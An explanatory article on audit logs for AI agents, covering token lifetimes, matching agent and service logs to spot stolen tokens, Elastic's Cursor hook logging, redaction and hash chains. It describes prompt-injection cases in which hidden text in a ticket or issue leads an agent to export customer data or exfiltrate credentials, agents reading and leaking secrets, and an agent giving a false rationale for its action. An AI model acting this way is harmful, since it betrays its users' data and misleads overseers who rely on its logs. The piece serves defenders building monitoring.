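# Audit logs for AI agents and the detection of stolen tokens

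## Agents, tokens and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the action the model chooses, and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the harness and the model together as the agent. That definition also suits an investigation, because a model by itself only produces text. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain records. The agents access the services they need, such as a help desk, a mail server or a database, with tokens, which are strings of characters used in place of a password.

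An audit record is a structured entry that an organisation keeps as evidence of who did what, when, with what authority and with what outcome. A company that runs agents needs these records to reconstruct what an agent did, perhaps weeks later and after a complaint, and to notice when somebody else is using the agent's tokens.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a software company runs an agent on its support desk. A customer writes that her firm has moved and asks for invoices to go to the new address, and the help desk files her message as ticket 4417. The harness sends the model some instructions, the ticket number and a list of available tools. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names a tool, get_ticket, and an argument, 4417. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness reads this text, turns it into a request to the help desk and attaches the token for that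 service. The help desk replies with the customer's message, which the harness puts into the model's next input.

A tool call is one such request, together with its arguments and result. Three more follow. The model first calls find_customer with the customer's email address. The harness sends the request to the customer database with a different token, and the database returns record 1093. The model then calls update_customer with the new address, and the database confirms the change. Finally, the model calls get_customer to check the record and writes a sentence telling the support staff that the address is up to date.

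Many harnesses make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced for July 2026, the update would travel roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_customer

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_customer",
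            "arguments": {"id": 1093, "address": "14 Mill Lane"}}}
```

The Authorization line contains the token that authorizes the agent to make the change. If a tool server uses authorization, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send this line with every web request, so the same token may cross the network hundreds of times during a long task.

### Kinds of token and how long they live

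The string after "Bearer" here is an access token. Agents also use several other kinds of credential, and for a defender the main difference between them is how long a stolen copy keeps working.

An API key is a string that a service issues to a developer once and that a program then sends with each request. It usually has no expiry date and works until somebody revokes it. A session cookie does a similar job for a browser. The website sets it after a person signs in, and an agent that operates the browser inherits it. Microsoft's ordinary session tokens expire after 24 hours without use and its persistent ones after 90 days, but each use restarts the period, so a session in regular use can continue indefinitely.

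OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize a program to act at a service without giving it a password, uses two tokens. The program shows the access token to the service. When that token expires, the program sends a refresh token to the issuer, the service that creates tokens, and receives a new access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) advised issuers to limit bearer access tokens to an hour or less, and common defaults are close to that. Microsoft gives each access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, though this can extend to 28 hours where client and service both support near-immediate revocation. Okta, another large identity company, sets 60 minutes for its built-in issuer (*What is the lifetime of the JWT tokens*). Refresh tokens last much longer. Okta's last 90 days, and Microsoft's last until someone revokes them or 90 days pass without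 use. The one-hour limit therefore offers little protection if a thief has taken both tokens.

A cloud service credential lets a program call a cloud provider's storage, databases and other services. The provider supplies temporary credentials to programs running on its servers. These generally expire within hours, and the machine fetches replacements automatically. Permanent credentials work much like API keys.

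### Why the owner does not notice a copy

Most of these are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that another holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The owner can therefore keep using a token after someone steals a copy. If a second person used a copy of the support agent's database token, the agent would go on updating addresses, and neither the harness nor the database would report an error.

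Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that requests made with a stolen token appear legitimate to the service. Stronger sign-in checks do not help after a token is stolen, because the user has already passed them. Microsoft warns that replay, in which someone other than the owner uses a copied token, succeeds even against accounts with multifactor authentication.

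Tokens can be copied in ordinary ways. Jones and Hardt mention that browser histories and web server logs keep any token a program has put into a page address, and that traffic behind a load balancer may no longer be encrypted. A log can therefore leak tokens, which limits what an audit record should hold. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, a software vendor's documentation, describes security records that include the user's identifier but omit the token and tool arguments. That is safer, but an investigator of ticket 4417 would need another log to learn which customer's record the agent changed.

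### Who can log what

Five parties may handle the update to record 1093, and each can write down only the part that passes through it.

| Party | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model output, tool calls with arguments, replies, and their order | Any use of the token by another program |
| Agent's machine | Running programs, file changes, network connections | The model's reasons; usually the content of encrypted traffic |
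| Network gateway | Requests that pass through it, with tool name and outcome | Requests that take another route |
| Issuer | Each token it creates or renews, and for whom | Most of what the holder then does at the service |
| Service called | Every request it receives, with the token's identity and the sender's address | The user's instructions and the model's input |

The harness can keep the fullest record of what the agent did. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes an operations agent whose log has nine types of event, with separate entries for tool calls, model outputs and approvals. But a harness need not handle the token at all. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that keeps the tokens for outside tools in a vault, where a proxy fetches the right one and makes the call. Anthropic's earlier design ran model-written code in the same container as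 the credentials, so an attacker only had to use a hidden instruction to get the model to read its own environment. The vault removes that danger, but the harness's log cannot show which token was used for a call, so an investigator needs the proxy's log to match calls to tokens.

A gateway is a checkpoint on the network between agents and services. It can identify the operation from the Mcp-Method and Mcp-Name lines in the request above without reading the body, but it cannot log requests that bypass it. *MCP Token Security*, published by Obot, which sells such gateways, gives the example of a client that holds a token for HubSpot, a customer-management service, and can use the same token on HubSpot directly. Local tools have a similar problem, because under MCP they take their credentials from the environment of the machine they run on, where other programs may be able to read them.

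The issuer's log is useful mainly for establishing whose token it was. When Auth0, which runs an issuing service, creates a token for an agent, it includes the agent's identifier in the log entry. Later uses of the token usually do not reach the issuer, unless the token is only a reference that the service receiving it has to look up with the issuer.

The log of the service that receives a token covers every use of that token, no matter who used it, but the identities recorded there can be wrong. Some tool servers pass a client's token directly to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this, partly because the second service's log may then show the wrong source and identity for a request.

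### Why a chat history is not an audit record

The support staff in the example have a transcript of their conversation with the agent, but it is not a sufficient record of what the agent did. It contains the request and the closing sentence about the address, but may not include the four tool calls. The closing sentence is model output, so it doesn't prove that the agent did what it says. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, when only the airline's database can show whether the reservation exists. Obot's *What to Log When an Agent Calls a Tool* adds that most chat programs don't keep their histories permanently, and tie each one to a single person's session.

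The model's context window, its working input, is also an unreliable record. When a task outgrows the window, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary or drop old tool results, and the removed content can be recovered only if it was stored elsewhere. For this reason, Anthropic keeps an append-only log of events outside both the window and the harness.

A company may have all the other logs and still be unable to match their entries. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (2026), a post on a personal engineering blog, follows one request through a chat log, an agent log, a tool log and the log of the service behind the tool. The agent log's request identifier does not appear in the chat log, so only the user's name and an approximate time connect the two. The tool log is matched to the agent log by customer account and time, which might be enough for one user with one task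 but will not be when forty agents are working for the same customer account in the same minute. The July 2026 version of MCP documents standard names for the fields that carry a trace identifier, so one identifier can follow a tool call from the harness to the tool server and on to whatever that server calls.

### Comparing the agent's log with the service's log

The service's log lists every use of a token, while the agent's log lists only the agent's own uses. If both logs are complete, a use that appears only in the service's log was not part of the agent's recorded work and needs an explanation. A company can therefore use the agent's log both to reconstruct the agent's work and to identify a stranger's use of the agent's token.

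Here are four lines from the agent's log of the invented task. H-3 and D-7 are identifiers for the tokens, useless for signing in.

| Time | Tool call | Token | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Help desk: get_ticket 4417 | H-3 | r1 | Ticket text |
| 10:02:14 | Database: find_customer | D-7 | r2 | Record 1093 |
| 10:02:19 | Database: update_customer 1093 | D-7 | r3 | Done |
| 10:02:21 | Database: get_customer 1093 | D-7 | r4 | Record 1093 |

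And four from the customer database:

| Time | Operation | Token | Request | Sender's address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | find_customer | D-7 | r2 | Company server |
| 10:02:19 | update_customer | D-7 | r3 | Company server |
| 10:02:21 | get_customer | D-7 | r4 | Company server |
| 10:41:50 | export_customers | D-7 | none | Unknown, outside |

Requests r2, r3 and r4 appear in both logs. The agent's call to the help desk, r1, isn't in the database's log because it went to a different service, which keeps its own log. The export at 10:41 has no match in the agent's log. If S is the set of requests under token D-7 in the database's log, and A is the set in the agent's log, the defender is looking for S minus A, which here contains only the export.

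Replay is the most obvious of several possible explanations, and the unfamiliar origin (the address, machine and client program a request comes from) supports it, though judging origins properly requires separate rules. A developer may also have copied the token into a script at home. Code that the agent wrote may have called the database directly, outside the harness's tools, or the harness may have crashed before it wrote the entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which the agent's log lists three emails with attachments and the mail gateway's records list four. The agent's log has a valid signature and is hash-chained, meaning that each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. But the gateway's records cannot establish whether the agent sent the fourth email, because the sending account is shared. A company that wants to draw conclusions from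 comparing such records should therefore give each agent a token that nothing else uses.

Comparing an agent's log with a service's logs requires an identifier that appears in both. Microsoft embeds two identifiers in its access tokens and copies them into its sign-in log and the logs of its mail, file and chat services. The token identifier is unique to one access token, while the session identifier is shared by all the tokens that descend from one sign-in. If a thief steals a refresh token, each access token he obtains with it will have a new token identifier that isn't in the agent's log, but the session identifier will still link it to the original sign-in. Microsoft reports that before these fields existed, investigators relied on complex joins between tables, often with limited accuracy. Some aggregated and background entries in the mail log still lack the identifiers.

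A call that appears only in the agent's log may have failed on the way, the service may have lost its records, or the agent's log may be false. *Notarized Agents* (2026) emphasizes the last possibility, because the same code that misbehaves also writes the log. It proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call, which the agent's owner can later find using a reference to the token.

The comparison also can't detect when an agent has been tricked into misusing its own token. If ticket 4417 had contained a hidden instruction to export the customer list and the agent had obeyed, the export would appear in both logs and S minus A would be empty. Matching entries show that the agent made the call, but not whether it should have. The comparison also doesn't cover actions that need no token, such as local file edits. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design in which a separate component signs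 and records every call that uses a credential, labels these edits as reported by the harness because no other party recorded them.

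## Recording every tool call: Elastic's coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work without a token, because they read and edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers the agent built into the code editor Cursor and then realised it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the recording system the company built and rolled out in May 2026. In about two months, the system collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

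The company already had endpoint detection software, which watches laptops for signs of intrusion, but it could not tell the agent's commands from the developer's because the agent's ran under the developer's account, inside programs the developer had started. After an incident, an investigator needs to know whether a person typed a command or a model generated it, perhaps because of an instruction hidden in a file the model had just read.

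### From hook to searchable store

Cursor has hooks, which are fixed points in the agent's loop where the editor runs an outside program and passes it a description of the current event. Elastic registered one 280-line script for thirteen of these points. They cover the start and end of a session, shell commands, calls to MCP servers, file reads and edits, failed tool calls, and sub-agents that the first agent starts.

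Suppose the agent is about to run a project's tests. Cursor pauses the command, starts the script and passes it the details. For this kind of event, Cursor waits for the script to reply "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The script replies "allow" before it does anything else, because a full disk or a bug in the logging code could otherwise hold up the agent. It then picks out the fields it needs, works out whether the agent ran in the editor window, on the command line or in a remote session, and appends one line to that day's log file. A data collector already installed on every company laptop reads the new line and sends it to Elasticsearch, the company's search database. The script deletes local log files after 30 days.

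Elastic decided to record everything without blocking anything. If the logging script crashes, Cursor still lets the action go ahead, unless the company has set that hook to block it. A bug in the script therefore means a missing log entry but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. As a result, a missing entry does not prove that the agent did nothing.

Each entry holds the time, the developer's name and email address, the machine, the client program, the model, a session identifier, the kind of event, the tool, and the command, file path or MCP server involved. A field called raw holds the original description from Cursor. The first version of the script kept little besides identity and this raw field, and analysts found searching miserable because the location of a shell command varied with the kind of event. Copying the important fields to the top of every entry fixed this. The raw field is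 still useful because Cursor changes its hooks often, and the field captures new details before anyone updates the script.

The rollout had failures that an inventory of installed software would not have shown. Cursor splits the script's path at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran and produced no error. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so the deployment tool reported success on every machine, but no events arrived until developers restarted the editor. Linux workstations had no management tool, and Cursor's console could send them a command but no files. Elastic therefore put the compressed script in the command, along with a fingerprint of the correct version, so that a machine with a missing or outdated copy installs the right one the next time a hook fires.

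### What the entries answered

File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the team. Before the rollout, the company listed only the MCP servers that people remembered to mention. The log recorded more than 300, 86% of which had only one or two users. Each server could give another outside party access to a developer's session.

The search for agents that read credential files needed more interpretation. Agents routinely open settings files that contain passwords to get connection details, so a single read means little. Elastic suggests comparing a machine with its own past. If it normally shows about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour from folders outside the project are worth investigating. The published query searches the file path field, which is empty in Elastic's sample entry for a shell command. It would miss an agent that prints a password file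 with a shell command, so a defender has to search the command field as well.

The 13 million figure counts events. One successful shell command can fire three hooks (before it runs, after it runs, and after any successful tool call), so the number of separate actions must be well below 13 million.

### Other places to record

A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the log file before the collector ships it. Elastic treats it as a warning sign when a machine stays active but its events stop, and recommends keeping a separate inventory of machines that have the agent installed. Hooks distributed through Cursor's console don't reach a developer who signs in with a personal account. The log doesn't include the prompt or the model's reasoning, so an agent following a hidden instruction can be detected only by its actions.

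A hook also records only the command, not what happens when it runs. "Run the tests" may start forty programs, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the entry holds little more than the script's name. The operating system's log can list each of those programs, but it cannot easily attribute them to the agent. An analyst can combine the two logs by matching entries on machine, user and time. To make this easier, Elastic uses the same field names for agent events as for its other security data.

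One gateway installation covers many agents, but it doesn't record local commands or file reads, which make up most of a coding agent's work. *Radio With No Radar* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article that presents a security vendor's view, points out that a gateway can also miss agents that run inside a business application, such as a customer-management system. Those agents' calls may never cross the company's network, and a hook on a laptop would miss them too. In that case, the application's own log is the main source.

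A company that writes its own harness can record far more than Elastic could from outside Cursor. Microsoft's operations agent, for example, logs the complete output of every tool and every handover between agents. Changes to the agent itself, such as its creation or deletion, go into a separate log of cloud resources. An investigator should collect that log too, since somebody may have altered the agent before it misbehaved.

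The model provider receives every model input, including the tool results that the harness sends back, from any machine that uses the account, so it could keep a record even when a laptop is lost. But it has only the harness's account of what the tools returned, and attackers may target its copies. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that run models for others. OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, then removed 125 endpoints from its list of those that retain no data. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos submitted about two million prompts containing decoy credentials to AI services between July and November 2026, and that third parties then used some of those credentials.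 *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a breach at one model host exposed conversations from another company's product. A provider's log is therefore better as a backup than as the main record, and a company should know how long the provider keeps it.

### One complete record

Take the call in which the support agent changed the address of customer 1093. A complete record of it might look like this, with invented values:

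```
{"time":      "2026-09-14T10:02:19.412Z",
 "trace":     "t-81f0",
 "call":      "r3",
 "parent":    "m3",
 "requester": "support-12",
 "agent":     "address-agent, build 2.4",
 "model":     "example-model-2026-08-01",
 "tool":      "customer-db / update_customer",
 "arguments": {"id": 1093, "address": "keyed-hash:9b41e7..."},
 "token_id":  "D-7",
 "origin":    {"machine": "agent-server-2",
               "address": "10.0.4.17", "client": "harness 5.1"},
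 "policy":    {"decision": "allow", "rule": "contact-details-v3"},
 "approval":  {"required": false, "by": null},
 "result":    {"status": "done", "record": 1093}}
```

An agent can make several calls within a second, so the time alone may not show their order. The trace identifier is the same on every record of the task. The parent identifier points to the record that led to this one, here m3, the model output that triggered the call. Microsoft includes both identifiers in every event. It also gives the start and end of a tool call a shared call identifier, so an analyst can pair them when several calls run at once.

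These links matter most when every step looks normal. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent issues, the problem reports attached to a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's permissions, so it can do all three, and the log shows a series of tool calls that look legitimate. An investigator could use parent identifiers to trace the read of the credentials file back to the model output that requested it, and then to the issue that had just entered the model's input. This shows what was in the model's input but does not prove that the issue caused the read. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends logging the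 model's own explanation as a "decision rationale", but that explanation may be unreliable.

The requester and the agent need separate fields because they often share an account. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents employees build inside customer-management systems and project trackers often run on those employees' credentials. The service's log then contains the employee's name whether she or the agent made the change. In the support example, the requester is the staff member who gave the agent the task, not the customer who wrote the ticket. The customer's message is material for the agent to work on and gives it no authority.

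The record holds the token's identifier, D-7, but not the token itself. The origin should include the machine, network address and client program, because any one of them can change for innocent reasons. If all three change together, a defender has more reason to be suspicious.

The policy and approval fields also record different facts. The policy field holds an automatic rule's decision and the rule's version, so that an investigator can later tell whether the rule was wrong or somebody had changed it. The approval field holds a person's decision. A useful entry records who approved the call, when, and which arguments that person saw, because the agent might change the arguments afterwards. It should also mark standing approvals, because a developer who chose "don't ask again" did not examine the agent's later calls.

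### Standard names for the fields

Companies that use several agents want them all to log the same fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report on their own operation, has conventions for this. It calls the record of one operation a span. Its field definitions include an identifier for each tool call and the arguments passed to the tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the name of the model that actually generated a response, but makes the full message history opt-in. A company that turns on standard reporting without changing the settings may therefore have no messages in its log.

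The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including the first conventions for MCP in 1.39. Release 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a saved search for the old name would silently miss every later record. The project has since moved the generative AI fields to their own repository. It makes sense to store the version of the conventions with each record.

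TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* makes the deeper objection that the agent fields don't record who authorised the agent and under what limits. They identify the software that ran, which is what a developer needs to fix a bug, but an auditor needs to know both. A company can add its own fields for the requester and the policy decision, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

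The table compares the fields that three of these sources describe with the complete record.

| Field | Elastic's entries | Microsoft's agent log | AWS's suggested fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace and parent | Session only | Trace, span and parent | Trace and session |
| Human requester | User and email | Not listed | Not listed |
| Agent | Agent and client program | Identifier and name | Identifier |
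| Model | Yes | In the model-call events | Not listed |
| Tool and arguments | Tool, with command, path or server | Tool and full arguments | Type of operation |
| Result | Outcome and duration | Full output | Outcome |
| Token identifier | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Origin | Machine | Not listed | Not listed |
| Policy and approval | Not listed | Human approvals | Not listed |

All three omit the token identifier, on which the comparison with a service's log depends.

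### Refused and failed calls

AWS warns against logging only errors, because an investigator also needs the successes to reconstruct a sequence. Omitting the failures is just as harmful. If ticket 4417 had contained the hidden export instruction and a gateway had refused the agent's request, the database would never have received or logged that request. Only the record of the refusal could lead anyone to the ticket, and the same sender might use the next ticket to ask for something the rules allow.

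Rejected requests can also expose a stolen token, because a thief often doesn't know what the token gives access to and has to find out by trying. If the database rejects a run of requests under D-7 for tables that the support agent never uses, those rejections may be the first visible sign that the token was copied, well before a successful export.

The record should distinguish a refusal by a rule, a refusal by a person, a rejected token, and a valid token with too few permissions, rather than marking them all "failed". Web services return a 401 code for a rejected token and a 403 for insufficient permissions. Some 401s are routine, because access tokens expire during long tasks. A 403 for an operation the agent has never attempted before is harder to explain.

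Some failures have no known outcome. If the harness stops waiting after thirty seconds, the database may still change the address afterwards. The log should record the status as "unknown", and a later check should settle it. Separate entries for the start and end of a call help identify these cases. Microsoft writes both, and Elastic's script writes an entry before a shell command runs, so after a crash the log shows a call that started but has no recorded end. But Elastic's script allows every call, so its log cannot contain a refusal by the script itself.

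### Passwords in the log

More detailed agent records are more likely to contain passwords. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the machine's environment variables instead. These are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers commonly keep passwords in them. The assistant leaked live passwords this way, and it repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

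A useful compromise is to log the names of the variables without their values. An entry with the name DATABASE_PASSWORD is enough for the company to know what it has to replace. Storing the full result of each tool call would have put a copy of every password in the log, while a record of the commands alone would have shown that the assistant printed the variables, but perhaps not which ones existed at the time.

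This kind of reading is common. Roleke, a blogger, planted realistic passwords and keys in six software projects and asked several coding agents to explore the projects and help set them up. Every agent leaked at least one secret from every project on every run. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists plain-text secrets among the four failures that the company's security testers kept finding.

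Commands can contain secrets too. When a user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approves a command and selects "don't ask again", the program saves the approval in a settings file, along with any password in the command. Some developers then published this file with their code. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found exposed passwords and keys in 1,122 public copies of the file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) instead reports 1,122 secrets, not files, plus another 1,160 from sources including old versions of projects and stored agent transcripts.

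Elastic's log has the same weakness. The company promises its developers that it doesn't log file contents, prompts or model responses, which made the system much easier for them to accept. But it does log whole command lines, including any passwords in them. It doesn't list command output among the things it leaves out. Each entry also keeps Cursor's original description of the event, so the log contains whatever Cursor puts there that the script doesn't remove.

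Stored records of coding-agent sessions can expose credentials, as happened at Cursor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, describes how an attacker obtained an access key that the company had issued to Fireworks, a model host, and used it to copy such records. A few contained unredacted credentials, affecting less than 0.01% of customers. The attacker used these credentials to get into several of Cursor's business tools, and from there reached source code and customer support data. With another stolen credential, the attacker placed a malicious extension on the server that supplies the editor's extensions, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor has since extended its scanning for secrets to more of its internal data, though this scanning finds a password only after it has been stored.

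### Redaction and hashing

AWS advises removing personal data before a record reaches storage. It calls this the only reliable place to do it, because everyone who later reads an unredacted log is a further exposure. The same reasoning applies to passwords, but they are harder to detect than tokens. A pattern can find many tokens because their issuers give them a recognisable prefix, whereas a password such as "sunflower22" has no standard format. A program that already holds the secrets can search for their exact values, though it will miss any copy that the agent has encoded differently.

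It is safer to keep the secret out of the session, as Anthropic's hosted service does with its vault. *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (Gold, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which Gold's agents generally use his keys without seeing their values. A log of the agent's input then contains no secrets to redact.

When a value is too sensitive to store but still useful to compare, a company can store a hash of it instead. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but you can't practically calculate the text from the string. In the record above, a hash replaces the customer's new address. If she complains that her invoices went to 9 Dock Street, an investigator can hash that address and compare the result with the record. He can also count how often the same address appears on different accounts,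 which might expose a fraud.

Hashed values can only be compared for equality. Nobody can search the hashes for all addresses in Mill Lane, and "14 Mill Lane" and "14 Mill Ln" produce unrelated hashes unless the program first puts addresses into a standard form. If the agent overwrote the old address and the log holds only its hash, the investigator can confirm a guess but cannot restore the record. To restore it, the company needs an encrypted copy of the address, with the key held by someone else.

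Plain hashes also give little protection to values that somebody can list. If a country has 30 million addresses, a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in three seconds and find the match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret number (the key), prevents this as long as the key is stored away from the log. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and the same computer would need roughly 10<sup>24</sup> years to try them all, so a plain hash of the token can serve as its identifier. Passwords that people choose are much easier to guess than random tokens, so the log should omit them.

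Hashing a whole shell command would destroy most of its value. For example, one of Elastic's searches relies on readable words to find commands that download a program and run it immediately. For shell commands, removing only the password is better.

### Who may read it, and for how long

Because every record names a requester, the log also shows how people work. Elastic hides the agent fields from its general security staff and gives full access only to the small team that runs the system. Before the rollout, it published an internal page explaining what it collects, who can search the data and why, and it reports no objections to the principle afterwards. The limited access will slow some investigations, because an analyst outside that team who is examining a suspicious laptop has to ask the team for the agent's commands.

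Elastic's log volume is modest. Thirteen million events from 1,100 machines in two months come to about 190 per machine per day. Assuming one kilobyte per event, the whole collection would take up 13 gigabytes. Storing the content of model calls takes much more space. The input to one call in Microsoft's documentation is 29,828 word fragments long, or about 120 kilobytes at four characters per fragment.

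The input also grows, since the harness typically sends the earlier conversation again with each call. If every call adds k characters, storing the complete input of n calls takes k × n(n + 1)/2 characters, while storing only the new part takes k × n. For a task of 50 calls, storing the complete input takes 25.5 times as much space. OpenTelemetry had a related problem with the number of entries, because its earlier conventions produced a separate event for every message. This made long conversations hard to search, which Greptime gives as the reason for the redesign in release 1.37.

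AWS suggests different retention periods for different purposes:

| Kind of log | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 7–14 days | Development |
| Operations | 30–90 days | Incidents and recent trends |
| Compliance | 1–7 years, depending on the rules that apply | Audits and legal disputes |

Full model inputs fit the first row, because they are large and likely to contain secrets. Ordinary tool-call records fit the second. Records of refusals, approvals and changes to permissions or money are small and may matter much later, so a company could reasonably keep them for the longest period, in storage that prevents alteration. Under a 90-day limit, a company that discovers a stolen token after four months will have lost the records of ordinary calls from the week of the theft.

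Keeping everything for years is also risky. The attacker copied session records from Cursor that were mostly from 2025, and some of the credentials in them still worked in autumn 2026.

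## Whether an agent's log can be trusted and read correctly

A log kept for seven years is of little use if somebody has altered it or if its reader draws conclusions it doesn't support. Agents make both problems harder. Part of an agent's log is text the model wrote about its own actions, and the analyst may be another model, as in the AI-assisted reconstruction of the July 2026 intrusion involving Hugging Face and OpenAI.

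### What the agent did, wrote and exchanged

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that sorts an agent's log entries into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers what the agent executed. The package wraps the agent's public functions in code that writes one entry when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails. The cognitive surface covers what the model wrote before acting, including plans, reasoning passages and confidence estimates. The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries. Every entry has a trace identifier and a timestamp.

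For the change to customer 1093, the operational entries would show that update_customer ran and how long it took. A cognitive entry might contain the sentence "The customer has moved, so I will update her address", and a contextual entry would hold the database request and the reply. Keeping the three types of entry separate makes discrepancies between them easy to find. If the model wrote that it was checking one record but the contextual entry shows an export of the whole table, an investigator should start with that discrepancy.

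Some details of the design limit its value as evidence. The package stores summaries of a function's arguments and results, so an investigator may need the database's log to learn which address the agent entered. Contextual entries normally go to an OpenTelemetry system instead of the local files, so someone who collects only the files gets the agent's actions and explanations but not its outside traffic. As with Elastic's script, a logging failure never stops the agent, so the log may have gaps. The paper calls the overhead minimal but reports no measurements of it, or of how much the three surfaces help an investigator.

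### Stated reasoning is testimony

A cognitive entry is good evidence that the model produced certain words at a certain time, but it doesn't prove that those words describe why the model acted. The model produced both the explanation and the tool call, and the log shows only the order in which they came. If the support agent had obeyed a hidden instruction to export the customer list, it could still have written "I am making a routine backup", and the log would have recorded that sentence accurately.

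Finding the cause of an agent's failure takes an experiment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that testing whether something in an agent's history caused a failure requires restoring the agent to the same state, changing only that thing, and letting the same agent continue. It criticises a study that used a model to label the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs without resuming any run to test a label. For ticket 4417, the company would rebuild the harness and a copy of the database as they stood before the export, delete the hidden instruction from the ticket, and run the agent again. It would need several runs with the instruction and several without, because a model's output can vary. This is possible only if the company kept the complete model input, which Elastic, for example, chose not to log.

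Logging an agent's reasoning can nevertheless make its errors easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on the logs of 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. Each run contained one planted error, and the models had to name the faulty step. With the agent's reasoning in the log, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Without it, their scores fell by 43.7, 42.1 and 45.7 percentage points respectively, to about 15% or lower. In one run, the agent reasoned that a book was ready to be placed, although an earlier step had recorded that the book wasn't there. Such a mistake may be much harder to recognise from the actions alone.

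The drop probably overstates the benefit for real failures. The benchmark's makers planted each error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt, which left traces in the reasoning. In 310 of the 311 runs, the reasoning stops right after the faulty step. A simple program that scores the words of each step separately, without comparing steps, found every error. Xu and Gao therefore filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, which lowered GPT-4.1's score by only 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by only 9.0. Rewording the faulty step's reasoning barely changed either model's score, but some traces survived, since the simple program still found 273 of 285 errors. A company has good reason to log an agent's reasoning as a guide to where to look, provided it labels the text as model output and protects it like any other record that may contain secrets.

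### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The harness may write a correct entry that an intruder later edits. A hash chain exposes such an edit by giving every entry a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

```
h(i) = H(h(i-1), r(i))
```

Here r(i) is the i-th entry, H is a hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Since h(3) depends on h(2), which depends on h(1), the last fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.

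Suppose the agent's log has three entries, and an intruder changes the second to hide an export but leaves the stored fingerprints alone. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Original entry | Stored h(i) | Entry after the edit | Recalculated h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer | 4c1e | find_customer | 4c1e |
| 2 | export_customers | 9a07 | get_customer 1093 | e35b |
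| 3 | update_customer 1093 | 71d2 | update_customer 1093 | 08fc |

An auditor recalculates the chain from the start and gets the fingerprint e35b for the second entry, but the log has 9a07. The third fingerprint doesn't match either, although nobody changed the third entry, because its calculation now starts from e35b. If the intruder replaces 9a07 with e35b, the first mismatch moves to the third entry. Deleting the second entry or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

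But the intruder can also replace 71d2 with 08fc. The chain is then consistent again, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. The formula is public, so anyone with write access to the log can recalculate a million fingerprints in seconds. Cutting off the end is even easier, because if the intruder deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain.

The chain also cannot reveal events that the harness never logged, for example because the agent's own code called the database directly. If the harness writes a false entry, the chain protects that entry from later changes but cannot show that it is false.

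Separate append-only storage makes an agent's log harder to rewrite. The harness sends each entry to a service that runs under another account and offers no way to change old entries. An intruder on the agent's machine can then add false entries but cannot alter those already sent. AgentTrace's log files are append-only in a weaker sense. The package only adds lines, but an administrator of the machine could still edit the files.

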